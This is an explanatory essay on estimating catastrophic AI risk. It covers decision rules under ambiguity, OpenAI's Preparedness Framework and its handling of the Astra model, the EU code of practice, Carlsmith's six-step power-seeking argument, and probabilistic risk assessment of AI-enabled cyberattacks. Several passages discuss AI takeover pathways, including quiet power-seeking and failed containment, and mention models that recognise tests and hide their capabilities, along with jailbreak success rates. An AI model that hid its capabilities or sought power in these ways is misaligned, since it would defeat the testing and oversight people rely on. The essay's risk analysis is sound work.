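In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a difficulty for Savage's rules. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather win $100 for drawing red than for drawing black. Most would also rather win $100 for drawing "black or yellow" than for drawing "red or yellow". No single probability fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

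Both choices favour the bet with known odds. Savage's defenders call this a mistake, but Ellsberg reported that some people kept to their choices after thinking the conflict through. Their reason is understandable, since they know much more about red than about black. AI risk is more like this situation than like a lottery.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), weakened Savage's rules to allow for such choices. A person who follows theirs acts as if she had a set of probabilities. She works out the expected value of each option under every probability in the set, notes the lowest, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. In Ellsberg's urn the chance of black lies anywhere between zero and two-thirds. The lowest expected value is $33 for red and $0 for black, and it is $67 for "black or yellow" and $33 for "red or yellow".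 The popular choices come out on top. (Evidence theory represents missing knowledge in another way, by separating the weight of evidence for a claim from the weight against it.)

A drawback of this kind of imprecise probability is that one extreme estimate can determine the decision. If the range is 0.1% to 25%, doing nothing has an expected loss of $25 trillion at the top of the range. Adopting the $1 trillion measure lowers the total to $21 trillion, including its price, so the rule favours the measure. It would do so even if 99 of 100 advisers thought the risk was 0.1%, as long as the minister kept the hundredth adviser's 25% in her set. The dispute over the right probability would then become one over which probabilities to include.

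Elga's two bets don't defeat the approach, because the woman can judge them as a package and accept it for a certain $5. Elga objected that once she has refused bet A, her reasons for and against bet B should be the same as if A had never been offered. This objection is a serious problem for a theory of individual belief, but less so for a government, which can draw up a budget and compare whole programmes. Officials should therefore avoid deciding on measures one at a time.

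The claim that every choice reveals a probability is also too strong, because a single choice reveals only a bound. If the minister accepts the $10 billion measure and stands by the other figures, she is acting as though the risk is at least 0.05%. If she rejects the $1 trillion measure, she is acting as though it is at most 5%. Together, the two decisions are consistent with any risk between those bounds, which differ by a factor of 100. More decisions would narrow the range, and Savage's theorem gives a single value because he assumed that people can rank every imaginable pair of options. But a minister can rationally have no settled preference between two programmes she has never considered.

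Under Savage's argument, she must still be consistent. She can keep a record of the bounds that her decisions imply. If she later refuses a measure that would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.02%, she can see from the record that this conflicts with her earlier approval, and she must change one of the decisions or explain the difference. Consistency doesn't make her estimates accurate, because someone who always acts on 0.1% is as consistent as someone who always acts on 25%.

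### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for decisions in which experts can't agree on probabilities. Analysts start with the options and test each against many possible futures, often thousands in a computer model. They look for the conditions under which an option fails, change the option to protect against them, and test it again. They aim for an option that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

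A common way to compare options is by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best one in the same future. Suppose the risk of the $100 trillion loss is 0.1% in one future and 25% in another. The minister can do nothing, adopt the $1 trillion measure now, or spend $10 billion on monitoring and adopt the measure if she sees a warning. Assume that monitoring has an 80% chance of giving a timely warning in the dangerous future and a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in the safe one, and that the measure works as well later as now.

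| Option | Regret if the risk is 0.1% | Regret if the risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | None | $4,000 billion |
| Adopt the measure now | $980 billion | None |
| Monitor and adopt on warning | $59 billion | $810 billion |

Monitoring has the smallest worst-case regret. To work this out, the minister had to estimate how often a warning comes in time, but not which future was more likely. If a warning comes in time in less than about 76% of cases, adopting the measure now has the smaller worst-case regret. How often warnings come in time is a much better question to argue about than the overall probability, because researchers can study which warning signs a dangerous model would show and how long people would have to respond.

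The method fails if the analysts leave out the future that occurs. It also gives no clear answer when every option does terribly in at least one future. Someone then has to judge which futures deserve more weight, and that judgement is very close to a probability. A plan to wait for a warning does not help if the catastrophe comes without one, which some people fear could happen with AI systems that recognize a test and hide what they can do.

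### Precaution

People often invoke the precautionary principle when they can't estimate a risk. In its crudest form, the principle is that nobody should do anything that might cause a disaster. Almost any action might, and so might doing nothing. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher known for his work on climate change, proposed a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argued that it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when four conditions hold:

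- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option secures.
- The other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic, not merely imaginable.

The first three come from the political philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner added the last to keep out far-fetched disasters.

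The first and third conditions are easy to accept when the risk is extinction from AI. Whether the second holds depends on the precaution. A few weeks of extra testing before a release delays the benefits only slightly, so most people could accept the loss. A permanent ban on advanced AI might deprive the world of new medicines that would save millions of lives, and many people care a great deal about that. Gardiner's principle therefore supports the testing much more strongly than the ban.

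The principle gives no guidance when the cautious option also has an unacceptable worst outcome. Someone who believes that a pause would leave the most powerful AI to a hostile dictatorship sees a possible catastrophe whether or not there is a pause. The fourth condition can also revive the original dispute, because sceptics often reply that an AI takeover isn't realistic. Settling that requires examining how a takeover would happen.

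### If-then commitments

A developer can also commit in advance that if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, the company will put certain protections in place or stop. Its employees then have to agree on whether the model has the capability and whether the protections are good enough, but not on the probability of catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability qualifies only if OpenAI can identify a causal pathway to such harm and measure progress towards it. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria suit a sudden cyberattack much better than a gradual loss of human authority.

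Each area has two levels. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a model that reaches it needs strong safeguards before release. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, and the model needs safeguards during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified standards for those safeguards, it commits to "halt further development."

Such a commitment can fail in several ways. Testers may miss the capability. The company may have set the threshold so high that serious harm occurs before it is reached. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, says the Critical threshold for cybersecurity appears very high. The promised response may be vague, or the company may not carry it out. OpenAI's leaders can reject recommendations from the internal safety group that oversees the framework, although a board committee supervises those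 leaders. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) bases the claim in its title on an analysis of what the document requires the company to do and what it only allows.

Competition weakens the commitment further. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It has to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise meaningfully. This reasoning relies on marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what would exist anyway. If several companies lower their requirements in turn, each step may look harmless even if they end up with much weaker protection than any of them first promised.

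### What OpenAI did when it could not rule out a critical capability

OpenAI had to apply the framework in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached this level.

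OpenAI did not have to show that the capability was present, or even probable, before it acted. This rule makes sense because a company that waits for proof will tend to act late. Testers can show that a model can do something by getting it to do it, but when they fail, a more skilled person may still succeed. The framework therefore treats a test result as a lower limit on what a model can do.

OpenAI tightened security around Astra, extended monitoring to all work in which the model acted as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't meet the new requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also planned to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning,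 a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra, so the "cannot rule out" finding was only part of the reason.

By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. The company now judged that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August. The cautious trigger had brought the stricter protections forward by about three and a half weeks.

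OpenAI never published a probability of catastrophe, and it isn't clear that one would have helped. Testers could check directly whether Astra could break into a hardened browser. But a probability for a narrower event could have helped in judging whether monitoring was worth its cost. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Suppose the monitoring cost $1 billion a year and halved the chance of an attack that would do $200 billion in damage. It would break even if the chance of such an attack without monitoring were 1% a year. Security experts could use past attacks and test results to discuss whether the chance is that high.

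OpenAI's response was milder than a full halt, because some work on Astra continued throughout, where it met the new requirements. The written commitment allows this, since it requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable standards. OpenAI wrote those standards itself and then decided that it had met them. In 2025 it had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the revision as future work.

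The decision to release Astra depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework gives no figure for what is sufficient. According to the earlier forum critique, it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. OpenAI has other defences, such as automated classifiers and restrictions on suspicious accounts. To judge the combination, an outsider would need to know how often an attack gets past all of them.

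### Acceptance criteria in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a broader version of the same approach. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but they may also show this in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, five days before the announcement about Astra. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law.

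The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the official text of the safety chapter, requires companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk", a legal term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. They may give these estimates in words, for example in a table that combines "unlikely" with "high impact".

They must then decide whether each risk is acceptable. For the main risks, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They also allow a safety margin, because a model may improve after the assessment, testers may fail to draw out its full abilities, and users may get round the safeguards. If a model scores just below a tier and earlier tests have tended to underestimate such models, a reasonable margin would put it in the higher tier. OpenAI's "cannot rule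 out" decision also favours the higher classification.

A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they aren't, or it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must take steps such as restricting or withdrawing the model. It must also strengthen its protections and repeat the assessment. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Stating these conditions makes a verdict in words much easier to check. For example, a company that calls a risk acceptable because no user has got past its filters can't easily keep to that verdict after someone does.

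The code doesn't set a level of acceptable risk. Each company chooses and defends its own, so two companies could reach opposite verdicts on identical models. Each must also find the overall systemic risk acceptable, though the code has no formula for combining a moderate risk of cyberattack with a low risk of losing control. The opening recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, but only as a reason for companies to consider current trends when they identify risks. This is much weaker than Gardiner's principle, which might require companies to choose the safest option.

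### Risk thresholds

A regulator could state how much risk is too much. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, such as finding unknown software flaws, with risk thresholds, which concern the probability of a given harm. For instance, a risk threshold might allow a model to add only a set number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage.

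They think risk thresholds are better in principle, because people care about capabilities only for the harm that may result. But risk estimates are not reliable enough to be the direct basis for deciding whether a company can release a model. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

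Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does over $100 billion in damage. Twenty groups attempt one each year, and without the model each has a 0.001% chance of success. The model may then raise each group's chance by up to 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005 points, to 0.006%. Experts would have to judge which capabilities would help a group that much, and testers could then look for those capabilities.

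The figures for the groups are guesses, but they are narrower and easier to challenge than a probability of human extinction. Jackson and colleagues point out that most existing thresholds are less precise. For example, companies promise to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a biological weapon, a phrase that people can interpret very differently. They describe one proposal to model a threat as a network of linked causes and calculate the probability that it crosses a set limit. If it does, the company has to pause a release or submit to an audit.

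Koessler and her co-authors think regulators are the most legitimate people to set such limits, since the public bears much of the risk. Someone would also have to keep the capability thresholds up to date. If the number of groups attempting an attack rose from twenty to a hundred, the limit would allow the model to add only 0.001 points to each group's chance of success. A model that was acceptable last year might then be too dangerous to offer, even though its capabilities hadn't changed.

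## Dividing the risk into pathways and questions

A regulator who limits how much a model may add to the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack has already divided AI risk in two ways. First, she has separated cyberattacks from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Cyberattacks and pandemics are parallel pathways, and either could lead to a catastrophe by itself. Second, she has divided the cyberattack pathway into successive steps that must both happen: a group attempts an attack, and the attempt succeeds.

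Adding a pathway to an assessment can only raise the estimate of total risk, while adding a step to a pathway can only lower the estimate for that pathway. Assessors who know the same facts will therefore tend to be alarmed if they list many pathways with few steps each, and reassured if they describe a single pathway in many steps.

### Parallel pathways

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses six pathways: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each runs from a hazard through an event to a harm. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model that could help someone make them, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the harm is mass injury and death.

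The main practical reason to divide risk this way is that protective measures differ between pathways. Checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist from using a model, but it does nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

No list of pathways is the only correct one. Chin finds existing categories "fairly subjective" and cites many alternatives. One sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organizational failures and rogue AI, while another has only two categories: accidents or misuse by people, and AI with the wrong goals. Pathways can also overlap. Two countries racing to build military AI might attack each other's networks and hand more and more decisions to machines, which would fit three of Chin's six categories. An assessor who adds up the pathways needs a rule to avoid counting this scenario three times, such as classifying each scenario by its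 initial cause.

Some risks don't form a chain. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex and tightly connected systems, small failures can combine into a disaster even when every part seems to work as intended. A minor disruption to a highly optimized supply chain might set off a collapse that nobody could have predicted as a sequence of steps. For risks like this, an assessor has to map how the parts of the system depend on each other.

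### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known division of a single pathway into steps is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The worry is that power helps with almost any objective, so a system with the wrong objective might try to take it from humans.

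His argument has six steps, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
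4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion in damage (65%).
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The probability of all six is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith warned that these figures were unstable. When he entered low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note announcing the change has no new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which ones he had revised.

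Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review his argument. Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Half of the estimates were 2% or lower. In 2023 a group of superforecasters worked through the same steps. The table compares the superforecasters' figures with Carlsmith's and with those of two reviewers, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

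| Step | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
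| All six multiplied | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 21 percentage points above the product of his estimates for each step, and the superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of theirs. A group's figures for separate steps don't have to multiply to its overall figure, so aggregation may explain part of the superforecasters' gap, but it can't explain Kokotajlo's because he is one person. He was wary of arguments with many stages, and the gap between his figures is a reason for assessors to ask for an overall estimate as well as one for each step.

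### How multiplication misleads

Multiplying six steps at 90% each gives 0.9⁶, or 53%, while six steps at 50% give 1.6%. Small biases also compound. If the right figure for every step is 90% and a cautious person says 80%, the result falls from 53% to 26%, although no single answer looks unreasonable.

The number of steps matters for the same reason. Many people hesitate to go above 90% for anything that hasn't happened yet. Someone who splits each of the six steps in two and answers 90% to all twelve questions ends up with a total of only 28%. Carlsmith knew of this danger and tried a version with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

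The bias can also run the other way. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report's reasoning but thought 5% "much too low". In his view, survival requires many things to go right. Suppose an assessor has no idea about six questions and answers 50% to each. The risk is 1.6% if catastrophe requires all six to go badly, but 98% if survival requires all six to go well. Which version applies depends on how a takeover would work, for instance on whether a single reckless developer could cause one even if all the others had been careful.

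A further problem is dependence between steps. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The multiplication is exact only if each figure is conditional on all the steps before it. Carlsmith's definitions meet this requirement, but people find it hard to follow when they estimate the figures. To judge step 5, a person must imagine a world in which AI systems have already done over $1 trillion in damage, despite any warnings and everyone's interest in preventing it. Governments and companies in that world have probably responded worse than most people expect of them today. Someone who answers step 5 with today's governments in mind will give a figure that is too low.

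If nobody knows how the steps depend on each other, we can infer much less from their separate probabilities about the chance that all of them happen. For two events with a 50% chance each, the chance of both is 50% if they always happen together and zero if they never do. It is 25% only if they are independent. In general, the chance of both lies between P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two probabilities. For two events at 90%, the bounds are 80% and 90%, so not knowing the dependence matters little when every step is likely. But if Carlsmith's six figures were separate probabilities instead of conditional ones, the chance of all six could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

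### Routes that skip a step

A catastrophe can happen even if one of the steps is false, so Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI by 2070. He noted, for example, that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, and that a system lacking one of the three properties might still seek power. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases.

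The fourth step is especially easy to skip. An AI system might gain power quietly, through persuasion, economic pressure or entirely legal means, and never do $1 trillion in visible damage. Carlsmith put the chance that steps 1 to 3 all happen at 20.8%, and in 35% of those cases he expected no damage on that scale. Suppose that in a tenth of the undamaged cases AI still takes over quietly. This adds

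0.208 × 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.7%,

and raises the total from 5.1% to 5.8%. If quiet takeovers happened in half of those cases, they would add 3.5 points. The tenth is a guess, but anyone who leaves this route out is also guessing, at zero.

Carlsmith also excluded whole pathways, such as AI that gives too much power to the wrong people. This was reasonable, since he was examining one worry and not AI risk as a whole, but it makes it a mistake to quote his 5% as the overall risk from AI.

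People also leave out assumptions they don't notice they are making. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated.

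An assessor can't include every route but can list the ones left out. For each of these, the list should give the step it skips, the reason for leaving it out, a rough size if there is any basis for one, and the evidence that would justify including it. A route left out because it seems tiny needs a different follow-up from one left out because nobody understands it.

### Choosing the level of detail

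A step needs dividing when one estimate has to cover very different situations. In a workshop on Carlsmith's argument, researchers noticed that some developers could succeed at alignment even if it is hard. To estimate step 4, they therefore had to average over worlds where careful developers use well-behaved AI for defence, worlds where every system is dangerous, and worlds where a single system takes over too fast for any response. Several participants also wanted to divide step 3 into how likely someone is to build a dangerous system and how hard it is to build a safe one, because these affect a company's decisions differently.

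It also helps to divide a step if its parts call for different evidence. "Advanced capability" is too vague to test, but hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda are separate skills that someone could measure. (How to estimate such parts is a separate problem.)

Carlsmith thought very exact wording can narrow the range of scenarios a step covers, although he also thought his own steps were too loosely worded for a prediction market and would fail anything like a clarity test. A threshold of $1 trillion is easier to check than "serious damage", but partly for that reason it leaves out quiet takeovers. Division should stop when nobody would investigate the parts separately or act differently because of them, since every extra step gives people another chance to set a probability slightly too low.

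### "Dissolving AI Risk"

"Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay, focused on the uncertainty about each step. The author, a health economist writing under a pseudonym, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know whether its estimates were wrong. The author surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. The questions resembled Carlsmith's steps but concerned AI that nobody controls, assumed the invention of human-level AI and had no 2070 deadline.

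The calculation used the whole distribution of answers instead of one figure for each step. In each of 5,000 simulations, a computer picked a respondent at random for each question and multiplied the selected answers together. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Low results were more common because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers can't offset it, since multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged.

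The headline estimate of 1.6% depends heavily on the kind of average used. The author converted the simulation results to odds, took their geometric mean and converted that back to a probability. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, this method gives about 2%, while the simple mean is about 15%. Some forecasters use the geometric mean to combine different people's opinions, and the author thought either average could be defended. But the essay describes its simulations as worlds we might be living in, and someone who has to act without knowing which world they are in needs the simple mean, as with the used car. For the essay's simulations, the simple mean was about 9.6%.

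The author borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on why astronomers see no alien civilizations. It suits that problem better, because the probability that our galaxy has no other civilization depends on the low end of the distribution, while the chance of a catastrophe depends on the mean.

Shuffling the answers also lowers the result. The simple mean is about 17% when each respondent's answers stay together, because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. Suppose one adviser gives 90% for each of six steps and another gives 30%. Multiplying each adviser's answers gives totals of 53% and 0.07%, with a mean of 27%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the mean falls to under 5%, because nearly all the combinations include both high and low answers. Whether that is an error depends on why each adviser's answers go together. Mixing reduces the effect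 of the first adviser's general pessimism, if that is the reason, but it discards information if she has noticed something that makes every step more likely.

The model's most serious limitation may be its fixed structure. It accounts for uncertainty about the size of six numbers, but not about whether the six steps are the right ones. The author tried merging some of the steps, which changed the headline result little, but the merged version still required every step to go wrong. The author also acknowledged that the model includes only one AI system, and containing one dangerous system doesn't ensure that people will contain the next.

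### The MTAIR model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project began by mapping how the main claims and disagreements about AI risk depend on one another. In 2023 its members published an interactive model of Carlsmith's argument. Users can enter their own figures, compare them with any reviewer's, and see how the result changes. They can also choose how much weight to give broader comparisons, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom or the way humans have displaced less intelligent species.

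The model exposes what happened in "Dissolving AI Risk". As users widen the uncertainty around Carlsmith's figures, the median risk falls from 5% to below 1%, but the mean hardly changes. For two uncertain quantities *x* and *y*,

mean of *xy* = (mean of *x*) × (mean of *y*) + covariance of *x* and *y*.

Being less sure about the steps does not make the world safer. The covariance measures whether the probabilities of two steps tend to be high together. If they are independent, it is zero, and more uncertainty leaves the mean of their product unchanged. If they tend to be high together, the mean rises. If users describe survival as the outcome that needs six successes, wider uncertainty raises the median risk.

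MTAIR's model still produces a number, based on weights that users set by their own judgement. It contains only one detailed argument, though its makers wanted to add others, including one in which survival needs many successes. They hoped the model would help people who disagree talk to each other, citing a dispute over old oil platforms off California in which a shared model helped 20 of 22 organizations agree on a plan. That may be too hopeful for AI, because the AI groups disagree about how a technology that doesn't exist yet would behave, whereas the Californian groups were choosing between options for existing platforms.

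### What a division is still good for

The faults in the arithmetic matter much less if the aim is to find the cruxes, the specific questions behind a disagreement. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is about three million times Thorstad's. Yet they nearly agree on whether the systems will be feasible, and both give a 98% probability that a permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. Almost all of their disagreement is about how hard alignment is and whether a dangerous AI could disempower everyone, so debating when advanced AI will arrive would do little to resolve it.

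Although the superforecasters' 1% estimate is lower than Carlsmith's, their figures for the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. Their figures for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought it more likely than he did that dangerous AI would be built, but they were far more confident that people would cope with it afterwards.

Koçak and colleagues looked for cruxes in a much larger set of arguments. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. The disputes about existential risk were mostly about forecasts and causal claims, and seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can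 control a superintelligence indefinitely, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The arguments came from podcast guests, who are not a representative sample, and language models sorted them, although two human coders checked the arguments of thirty speakers.

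Dividing the risk into steps can also help rank measures. Suppose better emergency plans would lower step 5 from 40% to 30%. This removes a quarter of the risk on Carlsmith's pathway whatever the figures for the other five steps are, so we can find the share *r* in the break-even formula without settling *p*. The ranking is more reliable than the total probability because errors in the other steps cancel out, but errors from omitted routes remain. If half of the real risk comes through routes that the plans don't affect, the plans remove only an eighth of the total risk.

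Halving any of the six probabilities halves the product, so research is most useful on the steps whose probabilities new evidence could change most. Carlsmith's sixth step, at 95%, has almost no room to rise. "Dissolving AI Risk" found that one of the steps that best separated low-risk simulations from high-risk ones was whether people could contain an AI system trying to take power. The only major difference between the survey's self-described experts and the other respondents was also on this step. The experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, and the others put it at about even. Both findings suggest studying containment, whichever average the author used.

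*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) applies the same idea to existing research. It examines claims similar to Carlsmith's, but separates out the claim that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test for this awareness in current models, but they can't test for the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

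Dividing the risk into steps also makes it easier to see how new evidence about one step affects the rest. A reader who becomes convinced that steps 1 and 2 have come true can set both probabilities to 100%, which raises Carlsmith's product from 5% to about 10%. She then has to ask whether how those steps came true, and how the companies involved behaved, should change her probabilities for the other four.

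## Estimating the parts that can be quantified

An assessor who has divided a pathway into steps can quantify the steps for which there is some evidence. Nuclear engineers did this half a century ago for reactor accidents that kill large numbers of people, before any had occurred.

### The nuclear precedent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

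An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what happens next. Suppose a large pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails 1% of the time, and the containment building then leaks 10% of the time. The yearly chance of a radioactive release is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = one in a million.

A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its causes. Suppose the emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, each with a 5% chance, or if their shared power supply fails, with a 0.75% chance. If these failures are independent, the chance that the cooling fails is about 0.25% + 0.75% = 1%. A third pump would lower this only to about 0.76%, while a second power supply would lower it to about 0.26%. An engineer can recommend the power supply without knowing how often pipes break, because that rate cancels out of the comparison.

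The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors with the danger from meteorites. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's methods but found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the estimate of overall risk was too high or too low, and it thought the executive summary described the study poorly. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

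Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. Its comparison of weak points was therefore useful, even though nobody could vouch for its estimate of the total risk. Regulators used the method much more afterwards.

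AI systems are harder to analyze this way. Engineers can divide a power plant into parts with known failure rates, such as pumps, but they can't do the same with a neural network. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Misuse is a more promising place to start because much of the pathway consists of human actions, and at least in cybersecurity, people have taken those actions often enough to leave records.

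### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has developed a detailed six-step method for such pathways. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The team first chose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. It narrowed the hundreds of possible combinations (560 by one count) to nine, ranging from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It favoured attacks that had been common and kept only those where it expected AI to make a difference.

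It then expressed each scenario as a product of four factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Modest changes in these factors compound, so if AI raises each by a fifth, the damage doubles. To estimate the chance of success, the team divided an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The team left out steps that help an attacker but aren't essential, and stopped dividing when more detail seemed likely to add more error than it removed.

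The third step was to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, as a baseline for calculating marginal risk. The team drew on incident reports, crime statistics and case studies, and asked a cybersecurity expert to review each model. To test the review process, it sent one expert twelve probabilities, including three it had falsified, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though he might have missed smaller errors.

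Nobody can directly observe how much a new AI model would help a criminal gang, so the team next used scores on two public tests as a proxy. The tests were Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of 40 real software flaws. For each factor, the team chose the more relevant test and picked five of its tasks in order of difficulty.

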